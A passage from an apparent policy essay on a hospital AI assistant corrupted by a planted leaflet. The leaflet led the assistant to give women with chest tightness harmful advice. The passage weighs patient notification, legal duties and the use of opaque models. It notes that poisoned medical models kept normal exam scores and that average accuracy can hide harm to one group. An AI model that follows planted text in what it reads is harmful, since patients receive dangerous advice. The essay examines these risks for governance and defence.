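The hospital has reasons to hold back. The message would frighten 396 women who are not in danger, and some might later ignore good advice from the hospital. Publishing how the attack worked could help others copy it. The hospital may also be unable to reach the right people, because website visitors often don't give their names, and a hospital that deletes conversations quickly to protect privacy loses its record of whom to warn.

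For chest pain, the case for telling them is much stronger. The message need only give the dates, warn that advice about chest tightness may have been wrong, and provide a number to call, without describing the attack. If the planted leaflet had only promoted one brand of hand cream, a notice on the website would probably be enough.

The law does not reliably require the hospital to send even the message about chest pain. The GDPR and HIPAA duties to notify patients depend on a breach of their personal data, and the leaflet may not have involved any. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which SpringLex reproduces, requires that people be told when a system listed in Annex III is helping to make decisions about them, but that notice covers ordinary use. NIS2 comes closest. It requires organisations to tell the users of a service about significant incidents likely to affect it, but only "where appropriate",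 which gives the hospital considerable room to say nothing.

### Whether a hospital may use a model it can't inspect

Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked. They relied on trials, and patients were better off for it. By the same reasoning, a hospital may use a model that nobody can fully explain if it has tested the model's answers and found them better than what patients would otherwise get. A rule against opaque models would exclude almost every language model now on sale.

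The comparison with drugs does not hold when somebody is trying to make the model fail. An outsider can change a model's answers by publishing text, but cannot change how a tested drug works in women that way. Tests on ordinary questions are also poor at detecting planted behaviour, since the poisoned medical models had normal exam scores. And patients usually have a doctor who can explain a drug's known risks, whereas the women in the example did not know there was a risk to accept.

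In this case, though, nobody needed to look inside the model, because the leaflet was a page of ordinary text that any nurse could have read. A hospital can better justify using an opaque model if it can inspect everything the model reads, records which sources each answer used, and limits the assistant to questions it has tested. Its justification is weak if its contract gives it no records, no right to test and no warning of known failures.

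### Lawful and still unfair

Article 15 requires the vendor to declare how accurate its system is, but an overall average can hide poor accuracy for one group. Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 questions a month and answers 95% correctly. Women with chest tightness ask 200 of them, and normally 10 of those answers are wrong. The leaflet raises the number of wrong answers to 150, or three-quarters of the answers these women get. Overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 93.6%, so a vendor that had declared 93% would still have made an accurate declaration.

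Some groups have little legal protection. Section 1557 covers sex, age and disability, but it does not name people who read poorly or live far from a hospital. A planted leaflet that discouraged rural patients from travelling for treatment could do as much harm as the one about women, and the hospital might have no specific duty to check whether the model's answers differed for rural patients.

Proof is another obstacle. The woman with heart damage has hospital records that show what the delay did to her. Another woman who followed the same advice may die of a heart attack at home, and her family may never learn that she asked the assistant. A third may have spent a frightened night doing breathing exercises but suffered no injury that a court would compensate.

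A hospital could also remove the inequality without helping anyone. It could have the assistant tell every patient with chest tightness to book a routine appointment. Men and women would then get the same advice and the assistant would pass a check for discrimination, but more people would have their heart attacks at home.
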